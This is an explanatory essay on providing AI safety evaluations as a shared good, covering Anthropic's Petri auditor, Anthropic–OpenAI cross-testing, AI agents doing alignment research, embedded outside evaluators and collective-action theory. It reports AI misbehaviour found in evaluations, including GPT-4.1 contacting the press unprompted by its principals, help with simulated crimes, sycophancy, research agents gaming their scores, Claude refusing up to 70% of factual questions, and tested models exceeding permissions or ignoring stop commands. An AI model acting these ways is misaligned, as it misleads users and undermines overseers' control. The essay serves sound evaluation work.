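With shared software, it is easier to tell whether others are using the same thing. Anthropic released Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, as open-source software in October 2025. It uses AI models to find out how another model behaves in situations that its developers might not think to test. An audit goes roughly as follows:

1. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" in ordinary language, describing a situation or kind of behaviour to explore.
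2. An AI model, the auditor, works out a scenario. It writes the standing instructions for the model under test, plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools that the model tries to use.
3. The two models exchange messages over many turns, and the auditor adapts its approach to the replies.
4. Another AI model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with a harmful request.
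5. The researcher reads the most worrying conversations and decides whether they show a real problem.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe a case in which an earlier version of this auditor told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that the model was running a large city's water supply during a drought. GPT-4.1 discovered that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. The auditor then added a list of press contacts to the output of a simulated tool, and GPT-4.1 emailed the reporters. Bowman and colleagues call this hint somewhat gratuitous. The example shows that GPT-4.1 could be led to contact the press, but gives little idea of how often it would do so unprompted.

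Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that in the first published tests, which started from 111 seed instructions, the tool drew out deception, attempts to escape oversight and help with misuse across 14 leading models. The choice of seeds strongly affects the scores. Bowman and colleagues had used a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 and warned that only clear differences between models meant anything. A model may also realise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic has addressed this in Petri 3.0 with an add-on called Dish, which can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in actual use. The new version also works with Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in more depth.

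In May 2026 Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it named UK AISI among the early outside users. Others can download the code without telling anyone, so a full count of users is impossible.

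The handover removes one reason for competitors to avoid Petri, since Anthropic no longer decides what goes into it. Petri, the best-known tool that a company has given away in this field, also depends on work that the British government had already paid for. According to The Decoder, Anthropic built it on Inspect, UK AISI's framework for running evaluations.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

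The water experiment was part of an exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI. In June and early July 2025 each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models so that the tests could run.

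Bowman and colleagues found that no model was egregiously misaligned, meaning intent on seriously harmful aims of its own. Overall, they judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated crimes, including bomb-making and terrorist attacks, often after a simple, direct request. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing excessively with the user.

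OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

Each company learned something about its own models from tests it hadn't written. The exchange also showed how closely a company's tests can depend on its own products. For one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused prompts that its human testers had found while attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude may have done well partly because nobody had searched for its weaknesses in the same way. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its software didn't work well with that model, and it could not use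 tests that required access to the models' private reasoning.

Both companies therefore warned against exact comparisons. OpenAI concluded that more standardised test software would make future exchanges easier, and said the American and British government centres could help. That is a fairly good argument against leaving all the work to one developer. The results were also partly out of date when they were published, because OpenAI had by then launched GPT-5, which neither company had included.

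### Research by AI agents

Leading developers can also do research that would be hard to organise elsewhere. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train ten known faults out of a model. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic. The faults were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

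For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier literature and results, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Another AI model checked the code for cheating, and the agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one advanced chip. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and all the agents could see the result before trying again.

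The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that achieves 90% of the possible improvement on one benchmark, 60% on another and none on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average is 50%. An agent had to make progress on every benchmark to get a good score.

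For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. But when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This is a reason for caution about relying on a single provider, because the agents needed several ways of measuring the same fault.

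Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

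Chen and colleagues stress that the contest was unequal. The agents could try repeatedly, whereas the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The winning score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated it. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

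Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so other developers can apply much of this work. The study also fits the view that a leading company can produce safety research quickly and cheaply. But the agents worked on faults that researchers already knew how to measure, often with public benchmarks from other groups, so the study provides little evidence about dangers that nobody can yet test for well.

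One of the experiments would have been difficult outside Anthropic. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to improve. With only about 2,400 training examples, the improved model scored close to the released model on the ten faults. A competitor can try the method on its own models, but it can't check this result without access to Anthropic's models.

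### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

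Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models as off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove certain narrowly defined information. METR may publicly dispute those cuts without revealing what they contained.

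Anthropic has said that outside evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, lacks that freedom because it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. The company compares its system to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners answer to a public regulator, while Anthropic chose its outside evaluator, METR.

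OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe how the agreements differ in scope.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
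| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a further study awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

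OpenAI promises the evaluators material such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the assessment. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

But this falls short of what Altman pledged. thezvi points out that the projects are short, that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes a similar criticism. METR had proposed in October that evaluators ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

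The sequence partly supports Amodei's "Race to the Top", since Anthropic made a public promise and its closest competitor quickly matched it. But the Hugging Face attack had already put OpenAI under pressure, and Altman said that slowing development had been a main topic at the company for weeks. When OpenAI announced the four agreements, it cited its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the government and leading AI companies. According to thezvi, it did not mention Altman's pledge. Competition may have led OpenAI to make the promise, but it was not enough to make OpenAI adopt the same terms.

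### Open global investment

Outside evaluators can report on a company, but they don't own it or decide what it builds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a different answer to private control, called "open global investment". Private companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities across a wide range of work, and people and institutions around the world could buy shares in those companies. Foreign governments could invest too, for example through pension or sovereign wealth funds. Each company's home government would continue to tax and regulate it.

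Bostrom argues that a company-led project would have more checks on it than one run by a single government. Decisions would need the support of both the company and its home government, whereas a state project would need only the government's. His model would also not need huge public budgets, and existing owners would probably resist it less than nationalisation.

Some critics object that founders and early investors would make fortunes from a technology they had helped make more dangerous. Bostrom replies that governments could tax such gains more heavily. Others worry that new investment would speed up development. Buying existing shares from other investors might avoid much of this, because the money would not go to the company. But people with no savings would still own nothing, and small shareholders would have little influence.

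Open global investment might change the incentive to pay for a shared safety test or standard, but it would not produce one by itself, because it concerns who builds advanced AI and who profits from it. A fund that owned shares in every leading developer would lose money if any of them had a serious accident. It would therefore benefit more from a common safety test than a single company would, and could press all the developers to contribute. But the fund would also want high returns, and owning a few per cent of a company would not entitle it to inspect unreleased models.

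## The case for joint provision or several providers

The arguments for joint provision and for plural provision overlap less than their supporters sometimes suggest. States that provide tests, standards or research jointly have to share control as well as the cost. This gives more countries a say, but the members can take a long time to agree. In plural provision, several states or organisations each pay for their own work. Users can compare the results and providers can catch one another's mistakes, but some results may not be comparable.

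### How few states are enough

In Olson's "privileged" group, one member gains enough from a shared good to pay for it alone. The political scientist Duncan Snidal considered groups with no such member in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). He argued that hegemonic stability theory assumes states can't act collectively without a dominant one. If a few large states together gain more than the good costs, they can supply it jointly.

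Suppose that m states split the cost equally. In the notation of Olson's inequality, each of them gains by taking part whenever

F × V > C / m.

In the earlier hypothetical, a programme costs $10 million and gives each of twenty states a $5 million benefit. No state would pay for it alone, and two states splitting the cost would only break even. Three states would pay about $3.3 million each and come out about $1.7 million ahead, even if the other seventeen paid nothing. Theorists of collective action call the smallest number of contributors who can gain this way k, which is three here and one in a privileged group.

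The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that any three states will pay, since each would rather be one of the seventeen that don't. But if one of the three withdraws, the other two no longer gain from continuing, so the programme ends and the state that withdrew loses its own $1.7 million gain. With four contributors, any one can leave knowing that the other three still gain from continuing, and then receive the full $5 million benefit without paying.

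So the members must be few enough for each departure to matter. They also have to see who has paid, and expect to go on dealing with one another, so that a state that stops paying can expect a response. Snidal thought a hegemon's decline might even help, because middle-sized states would lose their free ride and have a reason to contribute. (Robert Keohane had argued shortly before that institutions can keep cooperation going after such a decline.)

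AI testing meets some of these conditions. Only a few states have leading developers or well-staffed testing institutes, and they meet often. Contributions are harder to observe, because anyone can see whether a government has published a test, but not whether it has withheld its best test or most worrying result.

### Pooling researchers and money

Snidal later co-wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) with researchers from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper describes four bodies that states might create together. One would build scientific consensus, another would set standards, a third would widen access to advanced AI, and the fourth, the AI Safety Project, would do research.

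The Safety Project would bring leading researchers and engineers together and give them computing power and advanced models so they could look for technical ways to reduce the risks. It could work alongside research at companies. Ho and colleagues compare the project to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment.

CERN's members jointly fund and own machines that none of them would build alone. A Safety Project could buy chips in the same way, but companies would still own the advanced models, so Ho and colleagues expect the project to struggle to get access to them. They also doubt that drawing safety researchers away from the leading developers is worthwhile. Some of the co-authors worked for those developers, but the doubt is reasonable, because hiring someone from a company's safety team would benefit the world only if that person achieved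 more at the project than at the company.

One paper's table of what international bodies could achieve lists safety research as only a "maybe" for ensuring safe development and use, but lists scientific consensus and safety standards as a "yes". Something like the consensus body now exists, a United Nations scientific panel on AI that published a preliminary report in July 2026, but there is still no equivalent of CERN for AI safety.

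Blomquist and colleagues, including researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ask which parts of AI safety states could share. One obstacle is that some safety techniques also make models more capable. A government may therefore keep a safety tool to itself to protect its technological lead, even if sharing it would make everyone safer.

International standards for AI safety could develop as they did in nuclear, aviation and food safety, where countries first built rules at home and international standards grew out of them. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, led to reforms in the United States before it influenced standards elsewhere. Starting at home may also keep responsibility clear. If governments treat AI safety as everybody's job from the beginning, the few states and developers that control advanced models may feel less answerable for it.

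This history is better evidence for cooperation between national institutes than for a new central laboratory. It is also less reassuring than it looks, because the nuclear and food industries learned from accidents that mostly stayed local. But Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn that advanced AI may eventually pose fast-moving risks that cross borders.

Contributors to a joint fund would also need to decide what it should pay for. Blomquist and colleagues find that several international statements differ on what the shared good is. Scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 emphasised safety protocols and ways to verify them, while the Manhattan Declaration of the same month put scientific knowledge first. A United Nations advisory body also included institutions and infrastructure for developing AI.

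Scientists have come closer to agreement on research. The Singapore Consensus, first drawn up in 2025, lists problems that safety researchers should work on. Singapore hosted a second meeting in May 2026, after which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries revised the list. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and staff from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea.

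The revised list has four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them in use, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because incidents were increasing. The priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways for people to check safety work that developers have handed over to AI. A companion report adds ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and keeping records of what it does.

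The Singapore Consensus argues that competitors can share most safety research with little disadvantage to themselves, as long as they leave out sensitive intellectual property. For example, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models by common benchmarks, and no government can recall one after its release. A better way to make them safe would therefore help every country. But the Singapore Consensus can only inform those who fund research. For joint provision, states would have to pay for the research it lists and agree on who does which parts.

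### The International Network

The International Network is the nearest thing to joint provision among governments. The US agency now called CAISI founded it in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At the first meeting, the members promised to share research findings, test results and technical tools "as appropriate", which let each decide what to withhold.

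Shortly before that meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the Network's members to choose work that was urgent, suited to their skills and better done together. It suggested working towards consensus on some safety practices, particularly companies' safety frameworks, but the Network has since settled on a narrower aim.

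The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members renamed it after talks in San Diego. Its present name refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the UK became Network Coordinator, and attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. AISI, the British institute, describes the Network's job as strengthening the science behind evaluations.

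American influence remains strong, and NIST wants the Network's methods to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Still, the Network now has a coordinator other than its founder and has kept producing work. This supports Snidal's view only modestly, because the founder never left and nobody knows how well the other members would manage without it.

The members have also tested AI systems together. The UK, Singapore and Japan led an exercise on AI agents, which plan a course of action and use software tools to carry it out. Australia, Canada, the EU and others took part. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Its purpose was to improve shared methods for testing agents, so it was more useful to other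 testers than to a ministry that wanted a verdict on a particular product. It also showed that other members could lead technical work without waiting for the United States.

### Ten members agree on a method

In February 2026 the Network published a list of agreed practices and open questions from the San Diego talks. It published its first full guidance in July, when its members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses.

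The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) describes the steps of an evaluation. The evaluator first decides the test's purpose, such as comparing several models or judging how much one could help a hacker. It then defines the ability it wants to measure and states what it will leave out. Next it reviews existing benchmarks, reading the questions where it can. It checks whether a benchmark is so easy or so hard that all models score alike, and whether models may have seen the questions in training. Test developers can reduce this last problem by keeping questions or answers private.

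After that the evaluator sets the procedure, including the wording of prompts and the rules for scoring. It also tries different ways to bring out the model's full ability, since a poor prompt can make a capable model look weak. It should record any later change to the prompts or scoring, along with the reason and the effect. An AI model often does the grading, so the evaluator should compare a sample of its grades with human judgments. Finally, the evaluator runs the test, keeps logs and looks for faults in the code.

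Much of this would be familiar to a good research group, but the guidance gives new evaluators a starting point that ten members accept. It covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, experiments on whether AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, and the interpretation of results. Safety researchers care most about several of these. The members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

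The guidance also builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, from which it takes its three design principles: comparability, external validity (whether a result holds outside the test) and control of costs. Joint provision may usually work this way, with one member supplying a draft and the others amending it. This is quicker than writing everything together, but it gives the member with the most staff an advantage.

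Other members have each taken on a separate question. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a complete AI system rather than the model alone, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when resources are limited. This resembles the specialisation that Belfield wanted, although it has so far produced blog posts rather than laboratories.

### Several countries that build tests

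The main argument for having several providers is that if everyone uses the same test, they will all miss the dangers it fails to detect. Anthropic and OpenAI have already shown the value of outside tests by running their own evaluations on each other's models. Using several independent providers, each with its own secret questions, also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

These benefits depend on several countries being able to build and maintain good tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study from the China-based World Internet Conference, is a rough but useful guide to how many can. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

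The study covers 24 countries, 13 of them high-income. The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on every indicator, from S (the highest) to D. They did not calculate overall scores or rank the countries.

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A public benchmark or testing tool and a public dataset, both maintained and used by foreign institutions, plus international joint testing or an official testing platform |
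| A | A maintained benchmark, tool or dataset, plus joint testing, an official platform or foreign use |
| B | A benchmark, tool or dataset, plus maintenance, joint testing, an official platform or foreign use |
| C | A benchmark, tool, dataset or official platform |
| D | None of these |

The World Internet Conference treats tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Its published shares imply that 8 to 11 of the 24 countries reached one of these tiers for benchmarks. Across the four indicators of technical safety, 33 of the 96 ratings (34%) were S or A. Safety research accounts for 11 of these and control over deployment for 5, leaving 17 for benchmarks and adversarial testing together. Fewer than 40% of countries, at most nine, reached the top tiers for adversarial testing, so at least eight did for benchmarks. No technical indicator did better than safety research, so the upper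 limit is 11. The true number is probably near the bottom of the range, since 10 or 11 would leave only six or seven countries for adversarial testing, and "fewer than 40%" would be an odd way to describe that few out of 24.

Other kinds of capacity are spread unevenly too. Sixteen countries reached the top two tiers for writing and updating standards, 14 for taking part in international bodies and shared testing, and only seven for exchanging risk information and holding joint exercises. High-income countries were stronger overall. The gap in technical safety was widest for the lower-income group (Egypt, Ethiopia and India).

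There are enough countries to have several providers, but the ratings are weaker evidence that foreign institutions use their tests. Only tier S requires such use, which the researchers looked for in the documents that foreign developers publish about their models. A country can reach tier A without any foreign users if it maintains a dataset and joins an international test. Eight of the 24 countries belong to the International Network in their own right, so they can easily meet the second condition. The ratings also measure whether a test exists and is maintained, not how good it is. Because the researchers relied on public information, a government with excellent secret tests could be rated lower than it deserves.

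Tests that appear independent may also rely on the same tools or guidance. Evaluators in many countries can write their own questions but run them on UK AISI's Inspect software or follow NIST's advice on scoring. A mistake in the software or advice would then affect every test that relied on it.

### Chinese and European provision

China already has its own tests, frameworks and rules. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance runs ForesightSafety Bench, which tests models in simulated operating systems, databases and other settings where they can use tools. According to the World Internet Conference, some models exceeded their permissions or failed to stop when a person told them to. Zeng's institute thus supplied part of the evidence for Zeng's study. But American and European testers worry about the same danger, and testers anywhere could try to reproduce the findings.

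In July 2026 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published the second version of a framework for managing frontier AI risks. Chinese companies have signed a safety commitment organised by an industry alliance, much as Western companies signed one at the Seoul summit. The Chinese government has written separate rules for generative AI services, the labelling of AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and, in May 2026, agents.

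China is also building institutions for other countries. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated purposes include safe and fair development. It could become a joint provider with China as its largest member, or mainly a means of spreading Chinese technology and standards. A government that asks what else it accepts with an American test should ask the same about a Chinese one. For example, it might reasonably use a Chinese test of whether agents obey a stop command but decline Chinese rules on political content.

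The European Union is a form of joint provision, since its 27 member states share its rules and the AI Office that oversees general-purpose models. The legal obligations on those models have applied since August 2025, and the EU has powers to enforce them. An accompanying Code of Practice sets requirements for how developers test for serious risks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that evaluations under the Code must have internal validity (flaws in the test don't explain the result), external validity and reproducibility (others can repeat the evaluation).

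The EU also buys outside expertise, such as SecureBio's for biology tests, so a European provider doesn't have to develop everything itself. The EU adds a legal reason for developers to test properly and its own body to interpret the results. The AI Office's safety unit also takes part in the International Network, so the same institution can compete with American methods while helping to write them through the Network.

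Multiple providers could check one another. China and the United States can test each other's models, and each has a reason to look for faults that the other would rather not publicise. But they mostly have to work with models that are already public, because an American developer, for example, is unlikely to give a Chinese institute an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. Testing between rivals therefore works best after release, when it is too late to prevent some kinds of harm.

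### Delay, cost, leaks and incompatible results

Joint provision has so far been slow. The Network took 20 months from its founding to complete its first guidance, including more than seven months after the preliminary consensus in San Diego. By the Atlantic Council commission's count, developers release new frontier models far faster than that. Ho and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2023 and suggested that an international organisation work with expert bodies that can move faster, and that smaller groups of leading or like-minded states deal with urgent risks first. They acknowledged that a small group can decide more easily but may have more trouble winning over other countries later.

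The delay matters less for advice to define what a test measures and keep good logs, which will still be sound when the next model arrives. A set of test questions may be useless by then, and an institute that has to consult nine others before replacing it will usually be late. A greater concern is that the Network ran a joint test of agents in 2025 but still left agents out of its guidance a year later.

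Having several providers avoids this delay but duplicates some of the work. IFP estimates that a properly equipped American centre would need $84 million a year. Ten such centres would need $840 million, which is a lot for the smaller members but manageable for ten governments together. Skilled people are harder to find than money, and the centres would compete for them with one another and with the developers.

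Some duplication is useful, because a second team that repeats a test may find an error in the first team's work. If two institutes write separate secret question sets, one set remains usable when the other leaks. Ten institutes have much less reason to write the same basic software or translate the same public questions. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, and to start with light tests that show whether a closer look is worthwhile.

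Leaks are a stronger objection to joint provision, since every additional government that holds a sensitive test is another place it can be stolen from. If each holder had a 2% chance of leaking the test in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among ten independent holders would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A leaked list of general knowledge questions would be a nuisance, but a leaked test on pathogens could help someone build a weapon.

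The Canadian institute proposes what it calls selective disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends giving others enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. Evaluators would explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as data on chemical and biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. This greatly reduces the risk of sharing, but the other members can no longer repeat the test themselves, so they get the results without the full benefit of a second opinion. Independent national tests avoid this problem because the questions never need to leave the country.

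Several providers are more likely than one to produce conflicting results. The World Internet Conference points out that evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model if they classify risks differently or use different benchmarks and attacks. A developer could then advertise the most favourable result or hire the most lenient tester.

The Network's guidance partly solves this problem by separating how a tester obtains answers from how it scores them. The scoring should always be the same, so that different scores reflect different answers. The prompts may vary if the aim is to measure the most each model can do. Two institutes that follow this advice can use different prompts and still get comparable scores if they ask the same questions and publish their settings. The advice doesn't help when they measure different things, as when an American agency checks a Chinese model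 for censorship and a Chinese agency checks an American model for content that Chinese law forbids.

Governments can agree on how to evaluate AI without agreeing on how to regulate it. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Tiedrich (2026) observes that countries regulate AI differently but increasingly accept that current evaluations are inadequate. She expects that even with mature methods, some jurisdictions would require evaluations and others would leave them voluntary.

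The World Internet Conference proposes that countries first exchange methods and test together, and only later explore whether to recognise one another's results. Recognition would save developers from repeating tests in every market. Few governments are ready for it, since fewer than 30% of the countries in the study have stable arrangements for recognising foreign certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

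## Which parts of safety work one provider can supply for everyone

A government can use a safety test that another country wrote, but a safeguard that one developer builds into its own model doesn't protect the users of a rival's model. A provider can therefore do some safety work for everyone, but has to get others to do the rest. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the underlying difference in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions, but he pointed out that it sometimes depends on the largest contribution or the smallest.

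### Sum, maximum and minimum

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the contributions of n actors, and X for the amount of the good that all of them can use. Under the traditional rule, every contribution counts:

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.

For a best-shot good, only the largest counts:

X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

For a weakest-link good, only the smallest counts:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

If three actors contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, the amount of the good supplied is 16 when contributions add up, 9 when only the largest counts (a best-shot good), and 2 when only the smallest counts (a weakest-link good). The actor contributing 9 can improve a best-shot good by doing more, but it can improve a weakest-link good only by persuading or helping the actor contributing 2 to do more.

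Hirshleifer expected the best-shot rule to apply when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might win it, as in the search for a vaccine. The weakest-link rule fits cases where each actor is responsible for one link in a chain, such as one stretch of a sea wall.

The rules also create different incentives. An actor that contributes least to a weakest-link good reduces the amount that it can use itself, so it can't simply free-ride on the others. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary contributions fall less far short of the ideal for weakest-link goods than for best-shot goods, where a second-best contribution adds nothing. He thought the weakest-link incentive explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest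 Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the predicted pattern in experiments where people contributed in turn. The results support the theory, but states and companies have many motives that a laboratory game leaves out.

A weakest-link good can still end up at a low level. In a published correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) considered two actors who will each match the other's contribution, but only up to some limit. The actor with the lower limit stops first and the other then has no reason to continue, so the less interested actor sets the level for both.

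He also gave a formula for goods that lie between the sum and the minimum. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If w₁ is 1 and the other weights are zero, it is the weakest-link rule. If the weights decline gradually, the smallest contributions matter most, but the others still help. Much of AI safety seems to fit this mixed case.

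### When the leader pays alone

Free riding on a best-shot good does little harm as long as somebody supplies a good version, but a single supplier may stop too soon. Suppose a hypothetical test suite costs 60 a year to maintain and is worth 80 a year to the leader and 10 a year to each of ten others. The leader gains 20 a year by paying for it alone. The others, none of whom would pay 60 for a benefit of 10, together receive benefits worth 100 a year for nothing.

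If the leader's own benefit falls from 80 to 50, perhaps because it has built a private test for its own models, it would lose 10 a year by continuing to supply the suite at a cost of 60. It stops, although the suite is still worth 150 in total (50 to the leader and 100 to everyone else), two and a half times its cost. In Olson's inequality, F × V is now less than C.

The ten others could keep the suite going by paying the leader slightly more than 10 a year in total, or just over 1 each. Replacing the leader would cost much more. It would take at least seven of them, each paying about 8.6 for a benefit of 10, because six would only break even. On these figures, users should start contributing before a reluctant provider leaves.

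### Threat models and test sets

A threat model describes who might use an AI system to cause harm, how they would do it, and what the system would add to their abilities. It is close to a best-shot good, because a developer in any country can use the best one available. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the US institute published draft guidance in July 2024 listing the main threat profiles for misuse. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection. One competent team can answer this question for every developer and regulator. A full list of threats is closer to a sum of many people's contributions, because a virologist and a bank's fraud investigator will think of different threats.

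One good test set can also have many users. In July 2026 two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The test measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack.

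Even the best test may lose its value once it is public, because developers can train their models on it. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine sets of tasks, including two that developers could not have trained on. One of those two was PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test (90% to 91%), but trailed it on PortBench (44% to 60%).

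To combine the results, CAISI treated the models as students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then estimated the model abilities and test difficulties that best fitted all the scores. DeepSeek V4 came out about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it had come out level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI is hardly neutral about Chinese models, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check its set-up. A second test set that developers haven't seen is therefore worth paying for even when a good public one exists, so the pure best-shot rule overstates what one set can do.

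### Inspect

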